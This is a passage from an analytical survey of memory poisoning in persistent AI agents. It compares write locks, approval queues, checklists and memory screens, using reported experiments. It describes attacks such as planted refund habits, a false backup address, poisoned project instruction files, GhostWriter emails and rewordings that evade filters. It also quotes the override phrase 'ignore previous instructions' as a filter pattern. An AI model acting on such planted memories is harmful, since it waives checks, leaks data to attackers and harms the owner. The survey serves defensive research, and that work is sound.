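If instructions were more dangerous than facts, and the files separated the two properly, identity files should have done more harm than MEMORY.md, but they did less on all four models. The gap was 19.2 points on Opus 4.6 but only 5.2 points on Sonnet 4.5, which is small enough that a different choice of cases might reverse it.

Skill text, the most openly instructional of the four, did the least harm. Opus 4.6 acted on it in 3.3% of runs, compared with 80% for MEMORY.md. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are better at resisting out-of-place instructions in a skill's description. This resistance doesn't apply to scripts, because the agent usually runs them without reading them. An owner who guarded the rules and skill descriptions but left MEMORY.md open would therefore have blocked the less effective attacks.

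### What the comparison leaves open

The researchers wrote different attacks for different files, with 12 cases for MEMORY.md and 26 for the identity files (the agent's persona, its rules and the owner's profile). The MEMORY.md attacks may simply have been better written or better matched to the requests that triggered them.

The categories also don't match the distinction between instructions and facts. Wang and colleagues counted the false backup address as identity because it was in USER.md, although it is worded as a contact detail. They counted the refund habit as knowledge, although it removed a check just as an instruction to skip confirmation would. Many of the attacks in both categories were instructions, judged by what they made the agent do. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how the files differ than about how instructions differ from facts.

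The attack prompts also went directly to the agent rather than through a web page or an email. The results with preloaded content avoid this problem, but they rest on the assumption that the attacker's text reaches the file intact. If an outsider's claim has to go through consolidation first, the resulting entry might be vaguer and less effective.

The experiments also did not test how wide a range of tasks each entry affects. Each request was designed to trigger a particular planted entry, so the results show how much harm an entry did when it was relevant. A false rule in AGENTS.md might affect hundreds of unrelated tasks while the refund habit affects only refunds, and this design would not detect the difference. A better experiment would put the same content in both files, worded once as a rule and once as a description, and give the agent a long series of ordinary requests.

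Even with these limits, the results are a serious problem for any policy that sorts entries by file, because an attacker can choose entries that look like facts but can be as dangerous as rules.

### Restricting effects instead of files

One reply is to restrict entries according to what they do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the goal as a model that can read untrusted content for information without letting it change the model's goals, permissions or tool policies. On this view, the refund habit and the backup address need approval, but the restart time normally doesn't. The OpenClaw results are then no longer a counterexample, because the harmful entries in MEMORY.md count as instructions.

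This reply could become circular. If every entry that causes harm counts as an instruction, instructions are more dangerous than facts by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The distinction is useful only if somebody can apply it before the harm occurs. But nobody fully knows an entry's effect when the agent writes it, because later tools and requests can change that effect.

A broader policy would restrict every write that could justify a consequential action. The developer would start from the agent's tools and list the actions that could do serious harm if done wrongly, such as making payments, sending data outside the company, deleting files and granting access. Any entry that could supply the recipient, the usual procedure or the permission for one of these actions would need approval, even if it were worded as a fact. This policy is easier to apply than a general test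 of an entry's effect because the list of tools is known, and an address or account number is easy to spot.

The drawback is that *g* goes up again, because this policy would delay saving contacts and business routines, which are among the most useful things an assistant can remember. When Wang and colleagues told their agents to wait for approval before changing these files, the agents stopped saving most legitimate updates too. The list also goes out of date whenever the agent gains a new tool, and the owner would then have to review entries that the agent saved without approval.

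The restriction could instead apply when the agent acts. The agent could remember that refund batches normally go through without confirmation, but that memory would not count as confirmation. McCauley and colleagues similarly distinguish between tool output supplied as content for a task and authority delegated to govern the task. A document presented as an official decision doesn't gain authority by appearing in a tool's response, and it shouldn't gain authority when the agent summarises it in its notes.

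Learned rules that add a check, like the testing lesson, are generally safer than entries that remove one. They can still do harm, as when the policy Deng and colleagues describe made the agent refuse a legitimate request. But the owner can see a refusal and ask about it, whereas they may not notice a missing confirmation until the money is gone.

The argument holds in a narrower form. Operating instructions should be hard for an agent to change, because legitimate changes are infrequent, one person usually makes them, and a lock would barely inconvenience that person. But if the lock were the only defense, attackers would target whichever files remained open. It needs to be combined with a rule that no learned entry, however it is worded and wherever it is stored, can by itself waive a check or approve a recipient for sensitive data. Ordinary facts can then stay easy to write. Neither measure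 depends on the unproven claim that guidance affects more of an agent's behavior than facts do.

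## Write permissions, approval and review

The simplest way to make operating instructions hard for an agent to change is to keep them in a store that it can read but not write to, and give it a second store for what it learns. In the earlier notation, the store *S* splits into *S*ₒ for operating instructions and *S*ₗ for learned information. The retrieval function *R* reads from both, but the write function *W* can change only *S*ₗ. *S*ₒ therefore contains exactly what its owner last put there, even if the agent reads hostile emails.

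For the small company's agent, the confirmation rule would go in the locked store, and the agent would keep the restart time and the testing lesson in its own. The agent could still save the refund habit there too. In the next session, the model would then read both that refunds need confirmation and that they normally go through without it. The lock keeps the confirmation rule from being changed or deleted, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code that if two instructions contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

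### Locks and requests

Software outside the model enforces some write controls, while others depend on the model following its prompt. For example, the operator can own the instruction file under one account and run the agent under another that can only read it. The operating system then rejects the agent's attempts to edit the file, regardless of what the model outputs. Alternatively, the prompt can ask the agent not to edit the file. The model usually complies, but an attacker's text in its context can influence that decision.

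According to Anthropic, Claude Code itself enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md, the user's instruction file, only shape what the model tries to do. An owner can write a rule that denies access to a particular file, and Anthropic says this rule applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts.

Some locks also block more ways of editing memory than others. A file permission applies to every program that runs under the agent's account, including shell commands and scripts, but a block in a memory tool stops only edits made through that tool. An agent that also has a shell and the password to the memory service may be able to change the entry another way. An OpenClaw operator therefore has to restrict both the file tools and the shell. The agent also must not be able to change the settings that control the lock.

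Enforced limits seem to help some models more than others. Niu and colleagues ran 406 attack tasks, covering much more than memory, on OpenClaw and on SeClaw, a hardened version of it. With GPT-5.4, the attacks succeeded 70% of the time on OpenClaw and 22% on SeClaw. With Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate was already near 22% on OpenClaw and barely fell on SeClaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro was worse at resisting attacks on stored state on SeClaw than on OpenClaw. Part of SeClaw's advantage came from leaving out features that attackers could use, which also makes the agent less useful.

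### Asking the agent to wait

Wang and colleagues tested file protection by adding a written request to AGENTS.md. It covered the workspace files that hold the agent's memory, persona, rules and owner profile. Before making a change that could affect later sessions, such as one to preferences, contacts, procedures or behavioural rules, the agent was to show the proposed text and wait for the user's approval, without writing anything to the files in the same message. It was also to take special care with email and web addresses. The file tools were not restricted, so a model that ignored the request could still edit these files without approval.

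The researchers sent each model the attack messages from their main experiment and a matched set of legitimate requests, such as recording a refund policy or a contact's details. The table shows how often each model changed the files.

| Model | Malicious, no rule | Malicious, with rule | Legitimate, no rule | Legitimate, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% | 16.8% | 100% | 13.2% |
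| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Average | 87.0% | 5.0% | 100% | 6.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that file protection effectively stops the agent from learning, and that current models cannot reliably tell malicious changes from legitimate ones. The test is weak evidence for both claims. The rule required the agent to wait for approval whether a change was malicious or legitimate, so an obedient model would score zero in both columns with the rule. Sonnet's 13.2% measures how often it failed to ask. The paper also describes no step in which anyone answers the agent's proposals, so many of the updates counted as blocked may only have been awaiting approval. The examples of legitimate requests are the kind of entry that the rule singles out, so the test gives little evidence about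 whether an agent under this rule would still record a server's restart time.

If an owner were there to answer, the outcome would depend mostly on their decisions. An owner who judged every proposal correctly would get nearly all the legitimate updates, plus the 5% of malicious ones that the models wrote without asking. If the owner approved everything, the memory would probably have about as many malicious entries as before.

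If an agent takes approval through the chat, anyone who can send messages over the owner's usual channel, as the attackers in this test could, can approve a request by sending "yes". An outsider who can only send email might use a conditional command instead. This kind of attack made Gemini treat a user's "yes" to one question as consent to something else. A button that the software handles outside the conversation would avoid the second problem, because the model would have no reply to interpret.

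### Defences that leave the files open

The same study tried three text-based defences that leave the files writable and aim to stop the harmful action instead. It tested them only on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model on which the attacks worked best. Two are the safety facts in MEMORY.md and the principles in AGENTS.md that made Sonnet more careful when nothing was poisoned. The third is a skill called GuardianClaw, a checklist for the agent to go through before any consequential action.

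| Defence | Nothing poisoned | Poisoned knowledge | Poisoned identity files | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts in MEMORY.md | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Principles in AGENTS.md | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Checklist, installed but not loaded | 16.7% | 71.7% | 76.2% | 83.1% |
| Checklist, loaded each session | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

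The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better. The first item on the checklist is whether the owner gave a clear, specific instruction for the action. If the only basis is a habit or a stored note, the agent has to ask. For example, if asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent would find that "usual" is defined only in its own notes. The agent also has to consider whether the action is reversible, whether it affects many items at once, and whether a word like "routine" makes it sound less important than it is.

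Wang and colleagues attribute the checklist's better results to when it applies. It makes the agent verify the owner's intent just before acting, whereas the other two defences add background information that poisoned memory can override. This explanation is probably right but incomplete. The principles in AGENTS.md also included a warning that calling a task "routine" doesn't make it safe, yet attacks on the identity files succeeded about five times as often with the principles as with the checklist.

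But the checklist is also only text in the context. It had a second advantage because the researchers loaded it with an explicit command at the start of each session, which may have made it more prominent than a paragraph in a long rules file. When they installed it without that command, the agent never opened it, even before sensitive operations.

The scoring also favours caution, because any request for confirmation counted as a successful defence. An agent that asked about everything would have had a perfect score, and the researchers did not measure how often the checklist interrupted legitimate work. The checklist helped least against malicious skills, whose scripts agents usually run without reading. Scripts made up 14 of the 26 malicious-skill cases (54%), so the attack success rate of 63.8% is roughly what one would expect if nearly all the scripts still worked.

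### What current products allow

Letta, a platform for building agents, stores memory in labelled blocks of text. A developer can mark a block as read-only so that the memory tools cannot change it, according to Letta's *Shared memory*. Letta suggests this for company policies and reference data. The setting applies to the whole block, so a developer cannot let one agent edit a shared block while another only reads it. Letta says blocks are writable by default, including the persona block that guides how the agent behaves.

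Marking a block as read-only stops agents from changing it, but the developer's own programs can still replace its contents. Letta's documentation gives the example of a job that copies customer records into a block shared by several agents. If the developer made that block read-only and customers could type into their own records, text written by a customer could end up in a block that no agent can correct.

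Claude Code keeps its own notes, called "auto memory", separate from the user's CLAUDE.md file. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, these notes also include instructions it learns from the user. If a user says "always use pnpm, not npm" (two programs for installing code packages), Claude saves this in its notes, but it will edit CLAUDE.md if the user asks. The separation is therefore only a convention unless the owner adds a rule that denies edits to CLAUDE.md. A company can also install a central instruction file that individual developers can't exclude, although a session started with all instruction files turned off won't load it.

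By contrast, LangMem, a memory library from LangChain, changes the operating instructions directly. LangChain's *Long-term Memory in LLM Applications* treats an agent's core personality and response patterns as procedural memory, typically stored as rules in the prompt. LangChain's *How to Optimize a Prompt* explains how to feed past conversations and feedback to an optimiser, which rewrites the system prompt to fix problems such as missed requirements. This is efficient because the lesson goes directly into the text that most influences the agent. But conversation logs can contain text from outsiders, so developers have good reason to get someone to read the new prompt before an agent uses it.

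Hermes can require approval for every change to a skill, but the setting is off by default. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, when an owner turns it on, the software holds each change in a queue that survives restarts, and the owner can view the exact differences from the current version before approving or rejecting it. Chat apps cut long changes short, so the owner may have to use the command line to see a change in full. A similar setting covers memory entries. Hermes can also edit skills in shared folders outside its own, and Nous Research tells owners to use file permissions or a separate setup if those skills must stay unchanged.

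OpenClaw has moved from approving agent-written skills before use to correcting them afterwards. In June 2026, its skill documentation, *Skill Workshop*, said that agents could only draft skills. By default, the owner saw a prompt before an agent could put a draft into use. An unofficial guide, also called *Skill Workshop*, says that in an October release, agents edited their skills directly by default, without saving earlier versions. It reports that a test release on 15 October ended the old proposal process.

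By late November, OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* described changes that still take effect immediately, but the software first saves the previous version. The owner can undo a change by clicking a button or typing "undo". A security scanner rejects some dangerous content, and in an optional "propose" mode, background reviews save drafts for approval. The documentation gives no reason for the new default. Perhaps too few owners wanted to approve each skill, or drafts sat unread and the agents learned nothing.

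An owner can undo a change only if somebody notices it. OpenClaw shows background changes in its control panel, but announces them in the owner's messaging app only if the owner turns this on. It keeps the ten newest versions of each skill, so if the agent revises a poisoned skill enough times, the last clean version is lost. Restoring a skill also doesn't reverse what the agent did while using it, such as refunding money.

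### From a lesson to a standing rule

If the operating instructions are locked and nothing can be added to them, the testing lesson stays in the agent's notes, where it may not come up before the next deployment. A promotion process would let the owner turn it into an operating instruction. The agent can draft the change, but a person or another system has to approve it. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes the same division for deciding whether a task is finished. Agents may only propose that it is, a checker with read-only access decides, and unclear cases count as unfinished.

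The process starts after the second failed deployment, when the agent saves its lesson as usual and also drafts a proposed line for AGENTS.md. A good draft would be "Before deploying to production, run the full test suite, and stop if any test fails." Limiting the rule to production leaves developers free to try unfinished changes on the staging server. "Run the tests before deploying, because skipping them failed twice" is too vague for a standing rule, since it doesn't specify which deployments it covers or what to do if a test fails.

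As evidence, the agent attaches the records of the two failed deployments and a note that the lesson came from them rather than from an email. The reviewer can easily check the lesson by running the tests on the two versions that failed. If the tests catch both faults, the lesson is probably sound. If every test passes, the failures had some other cause and the rule would only have slowed deployments down. Two failures are enough evidence for a rule that adds a few minutes to each deployment, though they would be weak evidence for one that removed a safeguard.

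Existing systems vary in how much they check a skill before saving it. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah et al., 2026) compares 19 systems that create or revise skills. Voyager, an agent that builds up a library of skills, runs tests on each one. AutoSkill has a language model judge the skill, and Skill0 checks nothing. The survey's rule is that a system should save a skill only if it passes whatever check the designer has chosen. That rule is only as reliable as the check, and a model that judges a persuasive but false lesson can make the same mistake as the model that wrote it.

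The reviewer should see the exact change, because a summary can leave out an important clause. In OpenClaw's propose mode, the owner can compare a draft with the current skill in the control panel. In chat, the agent reads the waiting drafts and recommends which to keep, so an owner who relies on the recommendation is trusting the same model that wrote the drafts.

Approval also has to apply to the text the reviewer saw. OpenClaw's June design handled this with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if any character changes. Each proposed update recorded the hash of the skill it would replace. If the skill changed before the owner approved the update, the proposal became stale and somebody had to revise it. A later version of that design, which OpenClaw has since removed, also tied any evaluation results to one revision. This would stop an agent from getting a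 harmless draft approved and then altering it.

Once the owner approves, software with permission to write to the locked file makes the change. The agent never gets that permission. The software saves the old version along with the reason, the date and the approver's name. If deployments start to stall a month later, the owner can look up when and why the rule was added.

Rules also need a way to expire. OpenClaw archives a learned skill that nobody has used for 30 days. This keeps the collection small, but disuse is a poor test of whether a skill is still correct. A procedure for filing annual accounts would be archived every year, while a harmful shortcut in daily use would stay. The test also doesn't suit AGENTS.md, which loads in every session. A review date would work better for the testing rule, as would an expiry condition, such as the company adopting a deployment service that runs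 the tests itself. If nobody responds by the review date, the rule should stay, because deleting it would remove a check. A rule that waives a check should expire automatically if nobody responds.

Rollback has the least evidence behind it of any part of this process. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. They found that research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing or recovering it, and they call rollback the rarest capability. Nguyen and Tran designed a rollback procedure, but their records contain no case of anyone using it. Restoring the old AGENTS.md would be easy, but finding the notes and skills that the agent has since written under the influence of the bad rule is harder. For this reason, Ding and colleagues ask whether people can also reverse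 what came from each stored item.

Even after promotion, the testing rule is still text that the model may overlook. For a step that has to happen at a fixed point, Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that Claude Code runs at that point whatever the model decides. A company that never wants an untested deployment should probably respond to the agent's lesson by building the tests into the deployment script.

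### Too many requests for approval

Approval is useful only if the owner reads what the agent proposes. If one proposal in 500 is malicious, an owner who approves everything without looking is right 99.8% of the time and gets almost no practice at refusing. Most people would presumably stop reading closely and would then approve a malicious proposal that looked like the other 499.

Automatic warnings don't help if nearly all of them are false. Nguyen and Tran also tried an advisory checker that predicted whether a claim of completion should go ahead. It never cleared a claim that should have failed, but it would have blocked 518 cases, only two of them correctly. They did not give it the power to block.

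Owners may also tell the agent to stop asking for approval. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, a user's remark like this about small chores became a note that led agents to skip checks on large payments. If the approval rule is only a request in the prompt, such a note could permanently disable it. A lock would stay in place because the software enforcing it doesn't read the agent's notes.

A queue of drafts also needs a limit. OpenClaw holds up to 50 drafts for each agent, and when the queue is full, its background reviews save nothing more until the owner clears some. An outsider who could prompt the agent to write many trivial drafts might stop it from learning anything useful, or hide one harmful draft among the rest. The best way to keep approval meaningful is probably to require it for only a few things, such as changes to operating instructions, which are fairly rare.

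### Instructions that arrive already poisoned

Locking a file preserves whatever it already contains, including any instructions an attacker put there. Coding agents often read their instructions from files inside a software project, and developers routinely copy projects written by strangers. Wang and colleagues cite two demonstrations from 2025 of attacks through such files on Cursor and GitHub Copilot: a study by Yue Liu and others that introduced an attack called AIShellJack, and a report by the company Pillar Security. The attacker puts directions in the instruction file, and when a developer opens the project, the agent reads them as the project's own instructions. The agent doesn't have to write anything to memory for the attack to work.

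The useful controls apply when somebody else's file first becomes an instruction. Making the file read-only after that would not help, and could make things worse by preventing the agent from removing the bad text. Hermes does not load the skills in a copied project until the owner marks the project as trusted. The project's developers can still change a skill after that, so Hermes rescans each skill whenever its content changes and blocks dangerous ones. Claude Code asks for approval before a project's instruction file can bring in files from outside the project folder, which Anthropic says is meant to protect users from files that other people have added. But recent versions of Claude Code read a project's AGENTS.md by default if there is no CLAUDE.md, so a stranger's project can supply standing instructions without the user writing any.

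A file can also pick up bad content while the agent is helping create it. Claude Code's setup command analyzes a project and writes a first CLAUDE.md from the commands and conventions it finds there. If a stranger planted a false convention in the project's documentation, the command could copy it into CLAUDE.md before the owner locks the file. An optional version of the command shows its proposal before writing anything, so the owner has a chance to catch the false convention.

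### False facts in the open store

The design deliberately leaves the agent a store it can write to, and this is the largest gap because the agent can save false facts there as well as true ones. If the owner locked AGENTS.md, SOUL.md and USER.md, the agent could no longer save a false backup address to the owner's profile, but it could still save the address to MEMORY.md, where planted entries worked at least as well in the OpenClaw experiments. Locking MEMORY.md too would close this route, but the agent would then need approval to record routine facts, such as that the staging server restarts at 02:00.

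## Screening memories for instruction-like wording

An owner who doesn't want to approve every routine fact could let the agent write to its notes freely and have software check each new entry before saving it. The software would save a fact such as the staging server's restart time without review. If an entry reads as a command or a standing rule, the software could reject it, hold it for review, or rewrite it as a plain statement. The agent's choice of file doesn't matter as long as every write is screened.

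### Scoring a candidate entry

In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan proposes a simple version of this screening for the security company Forcepoint. The software stores each memory with its source, whether the user has confirmed it, and a risk score. Fixed rules add points to the score.

| Signal | Points |
|---|---|
| Wording meant to shape later behaviour, such as "from now on" or "remember this" | 30 |
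| A contact, domain or supplier that is new to the organisation | 30 |
| A conflict with an existing memory | 40 |
| A sensitive subject, such as payments, banking details or security contacts | 20 |

Faizan also considers the source's reputation, which ranges from low risk for a company wiki to high risk for an unknown web page, but doesn't assign points to it. If the score is high, the software rejects the entry, quarantines it, asks the user to confirm it or marks it as untrusted. An entry that conflicts with an existing memory always waits for the user's decision. Faizan presents this as a proposal with a short demonstration program and reports no test of how well it works.

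Hermes already scans memory entries and blocks those that match known patterns of prompt injection or credential theft, or that contain invisible characters. GitLab's *CVE-2026-10223* (2026) records a security flaw in this scanner, in versions up to the end of April. According to VulDB's *NousResearch hermes-agent &lt;= v2026.4.30 Injection (CWE-74)*, the fixed patterns missed slightly reworded phrases.

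### The sample entries under a filter

Dash and colleagues list phrases that openly worded attacks tend to use, including "remember", "always", "from now on" and "the user prefers". Suppose the small company builds a filter from these phrases and also blocks any entry written in the imperative.

| Entry | Filter's decision | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation rule | Passes | Useful |
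| Length preference | Blocked for "the user prefers" | Useful |
| Restart time | Passes | Useful |
| Refund habit | Passes | Harmful |
| Testing lesson | Blocked as a command | Useful |
| Backup address | Passes | Harmful |

The filter gets four of the six wrong. It blocks the lesson that would prevent another failed deployment and saves the sentence that makes unconfirmed refunds look normal.

Faizan's full scheme would do better, but only because of signals unrelated to wording. The backup address would score 30 points as a new contact. The refund habit would score 20 for concerning payments, and 40 more if the software detected that it conflicts with the confirmation rule. That would require the software to compare new memories with the operating instructions and recognize contradictions. The demonstration program makes no such comparison. Under its rules, the refund habit would score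 25 points for being unconfirmed, the same as the restart time, and both would fall below the limit of 50.

Keyword lists can also catch ordinary business language. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes an earlier screen that combines keywords with a language model classifier and a trust score. One of its keywords is "refer", which would match a note to refer billing questions to the finance team.

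### Four detectors on MPBench

More sophisticated detectors have the same weakness. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection detectors on attack texts from MPBench and on harmless texts. PIGuard and CommandSans use small classifiers, DataFilter uses a language model trained for the task, and PromptArmor prompts a much larger general model to look for injections. The researchers also retrained or adapted three of them to detect memory poisoning.

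In the next table, the true positive rate is the share of attacks a detector flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flagged. Open attacks contain commands or repeated claims. Disguised attacks are false facts, false records of past tasks and planted skill steps.

| Detector | True positives | False positives | Open attacks flagged | Disguised attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
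| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

The original PromptArmor was the best of these overall, but it detected 84.44% of open attacks and only 42.50% of disguised ones. Its overall rate was 67.67% because about six in ten of the attacks were open, and it would drop to 42.50% against an attacker who used only disguised ones.

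Some of the other tools raise too many false alarms to be usable. If an agent saves 200 harmless notes a month, PromptArmor would block about two of them, while the original CommandSans would block 90 and DataFilter more than 100.

Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brought no meaningful improvement, which seems to understate the gains for two of the detectors. After retraining, CommandSans flagged more attacks and far fewer harmless texts, and PIGuard flagged two and a half times as many disguised attacks. Still, no version caught half of the disguised attacks. One language model wrote all the benchmark's attacks from templates, so if the training texts came from the same source, a retrained detector may partly have learned to recognize patterns in that model's writing.

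### Why rewording defeats a test of form

A filter that checks a memory's wording can only look for features such as an imperative verb or the word "always", but a description like the refund habit can change the agent's behaviour without containing any of them.

An attacker can turn almost any command into a description by presenting the desired action as a custom, a policy or something that somebody has already agreed to. The filter fails if it misses even one wording that would produce the action. Blocking all statements about customs and policies would stop these attacks, but it would also prevent the assistant from recording how its company normally works, leaving it of little use.

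A screen that rewrites commands as statements has the same problem. If an attacker writes "skip confirmation for refunds" and the screen stores "refunds need no confirmation," the screen itself has created a memory that could lead the agent to skip confirmation. Storing "an unknown sender wrote that refunds need no confirmation" would be safer, but only because it keeps the source.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a memory system against false statements that contained no command. A language model wrote 360 short exchanges contradicting facts in a memory benchmark, such as how many playlists a user has. The memory system, which Karunanidhi's company develops, checks each entry's structure, looks for secrets such as passwords, applies rules against injection and, for riskier entries, consults a language model. These checks caught 83.2% of the injected instructions in a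 separate test but none of the 360 false statements. The share of questions the agent answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%.

Karunanidhi argues that a better text detector would not help, because recognising a false statement generally requires information from outside the text. For example, a screen could not catch a wrong number of playlists without access to the correct one. The argument is convincing for an isolated fact, but the refund habit is slightly easier to check because the company has a written rule to compare it with.

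Wording also affects how cautious an agent is. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that commands on a web page led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check other sources while plain statements did not, although it compared only three cases.

An attacker can poison an agent's memory without using false statements. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of interfering with how an agent forms memories. Two involve false content or fabricated evidence. In the other three, every record is genuine, but the attacker influences which records the agent keeps, the order in which it consolidates them, or whether a lesson seems to apply outside its original setting. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time on average with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A keyword filter did not change this rate, cleaning the stored text lowered it by 0.3 percentage points, and using a language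 model as a judge lowered it by 1.3 points.

The 58.8% is not an estimate of everyday risk, because the benchmark counts only questions that the agent answered properly without poisoning and assumes that the attacker can interfere in these ways. But all the defences were tested against the same attacks, and screening text barely helped against any of the five kinds.

### GhostWriter and AM-Sentry

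Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an attack and a more elaborate screen. Their attack, GhostWriter, reaches an office assistant through emails and calendar invitations. The attacker adjusts each message to resemble particular later requests, so that a search of the agent's memory is more likely to return it when those requests are made.

They wrote 16 scenarios, each with a directive and a descriptive version. In one scenario, the directive version is an order to copy a certain address on all client correspondence. The descriptive version introduces the person at that address as a new colleague who handles records, and includes a polite request to copy them. The descriptive versions therefore avoid commanding language, but they are not always pure statements of fact.

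The team ran the scenarios on five memory systems with four models. The write success rate, which is the share of attempts that left the attacker's content in memory, averaged about 98%, and the activation rate averaged about 60%. The write success rate was high mainly because most of the systems save nearly everything they receive. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform the text before saving it, had lower rates.

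Existing detectors did even worse here than on MPBench. DataFilter caught none of the messages. PromptArmor, this time running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of the directive messages and 6% of the descriptive ones.

The team's own defence, AM-Sentry, has a language model judge each entry before the agent saves it. A developer can choose one of three saving policies. Under the lightest, the usefulness policy, the model decides only whether the entry is likely to be useful later.

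Under the four-score policy, the model rates the entry's origin *o*, reliability *r*, type *t* and usefulness *u* from 0 to 1. Ordinary code then calculates a usefulness score *U* and a vulnerability score *V*:

*U* = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

*V* = *t* × (1 − *o*)

The software saves the entry only if *U* is above 0.4 and *V* is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1, a workflow 0.7, a preference 0.5, contact information 0.1 and a fact 0. Origin scores range from 1 for the user down to 0.2 for an untrusted sender and 0 for an unknown source.

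Under this formula, the refund habit would have a vulnerability score of 0 if the model classed it as a fact, whoever sent it. Even if the model classed it as a workflow from an untrusted sender, it would score 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, just under the limit. The backup address would score 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Both would enter memory if the model also rated them useful. The scale has no rating for lessons from the agent's own work, so the testing lesson might count as an instruction of unknown origin. The software would then score it 1 × 1 = 1 and reject it.

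The strictest option, the checklist policy, gives each entry seven ratings, with higher meaning safer. The software immediately rejects an entry that scores below 0.6 for vulnerability, meaning its potential to cause harm or change the agent's behaviour. It combines the other six ratings into a final score and rejects anything below 0.4. Source trust and sensitivity count for 30% each, and contradictions, directive wording, verifiability and a clear future use count for 10% each. A second model then looks for signs that the entry has manipulated the first.

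Each policy can run with or without a retrieval screen, which makes six configurations. In the screen, a model checks the memories that a search returns before the agent reads them. It drops those that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information or contain unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. It also drops directives, unless they come from a trusted source.

The next table gives results for the descriptive messages, which were the hardest to detect. The middle column counts malicious entries saved, and the last column counts complete attacks.

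| Saving policy | Malicious entries saved, by model | Attack success rate with the retrieval screen |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | DeepSeek about 80%, GPT-5.4-mini about 97%, Gemini nearly all | Much improved, and similar to the four-score policy |
| Four-score | Gemini 70–84%, GPT-5.4-mini 71% at best, DeepSeek little changed | Much improved, and similar to the usefulness policy |
| Checklist | 15% on average for these three models, Llama 77% | Below 12% for these three models, Llama 20% |

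The checklist policy clearly worked best, but this is only weak evidence for judging entries by their wording. Directive wording accounts for only a tenth of the policy's final score, and the vulnerability rating, which can get an entry rejected outright, is based on what the entry might cause. The checklist also changed several things at once, so the results don't show which of them mattered. The small Llama model did badly with the checklist, which suggests that the method needs a capable model to judge entries. The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence, and the team chose the weights in its formulas by intuition.

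AM-Sentry seemed to reduce usefulness only slightly. The team tested recall and simple tasks after a simulated week of 32 emails and calendar events. On A-Mem, the memory system they report in most detail, the checklist or the retrieval screen typically lowered a score for similarity to the reference answer by 0.01 to 0.04. The four-score policy sometimes produced better answers than no policy. With GPT-5.4-mini, the usefulness policy reduced the share of correct tool calls, but stricter policies generally raised it again.

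These tests mostly concern facts such as deadlines and meeting rooms, so losing a learned rule would hardly affect the results. The checklist would probably reject the testing lesson, because the lesson is meant to change the agent's behaviour. ExpeL, the one system that stores records of past attempts instead of facts, did tend to become less useful as the policies grew stricter.

### Different thresholds for different kinds of entry

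A screen could be stricter about some kinds of entry than others. In *When to Remember, When to Abstain*, Owolabi, Gupta and Wang (2026) tested this idea at Meta with a system that builds a user's first profile from existing material. A model extracts claims about the user and gives each a confidence score, and the software drops those that score too low. For 100 invented people, the source material supported 77.9% of claims about values and beliefs but 96.2% of all other claims.

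With a single threshold for everything, 6.2% of the saved claims had no support in the source. Using a stricter threshold for values alone reduced this to 4.0% and kept an estimated 83% of the source's important facts, compared with 70% before. The improvement is modest, but the method needs no extra model calls.

The method catches a model's careless guesses but not false claims planted by an attacker. The source usually supports a planted claim fully, because the attacker's email does contain it. The careless guesses also happened to cluster in one category, whereas an attacker can choose which category to imitate.

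AM-Sentry's four-score policy already, in effect, sets different thresholds for different types of entry. An entry passes the vulnerability test if *o* > 1 − 0.6/*t*, so an instruction needs an origin score above 0.4 and a workflow above about 0.14. Preferences, contact information and facts pass whatever their origin. Torres and colleagues illustrate GhostWriter with an email that gives a false new address for a colleague. Their formula would treat that email as contact information, one of the safest types.

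It would make more sense to set the thresholds by what an entry could lead to. Faizan's extra points for payments and banking details partly do this. The refund habit would still be hard to catch because it contains no address or account number for a simple pattern to match. The software would need to recognise that it is about refunds.

### What screening costs and where it helps

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the drawbacks of screening when nobody is attacking. The test used 750 turns of ordinary conversation and repeated every condition three times. Eight fixed patterns for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" never matched anything. A language model that checked each turn before it entered memory blocked the same three turns every time and used 1.5% more tokens.

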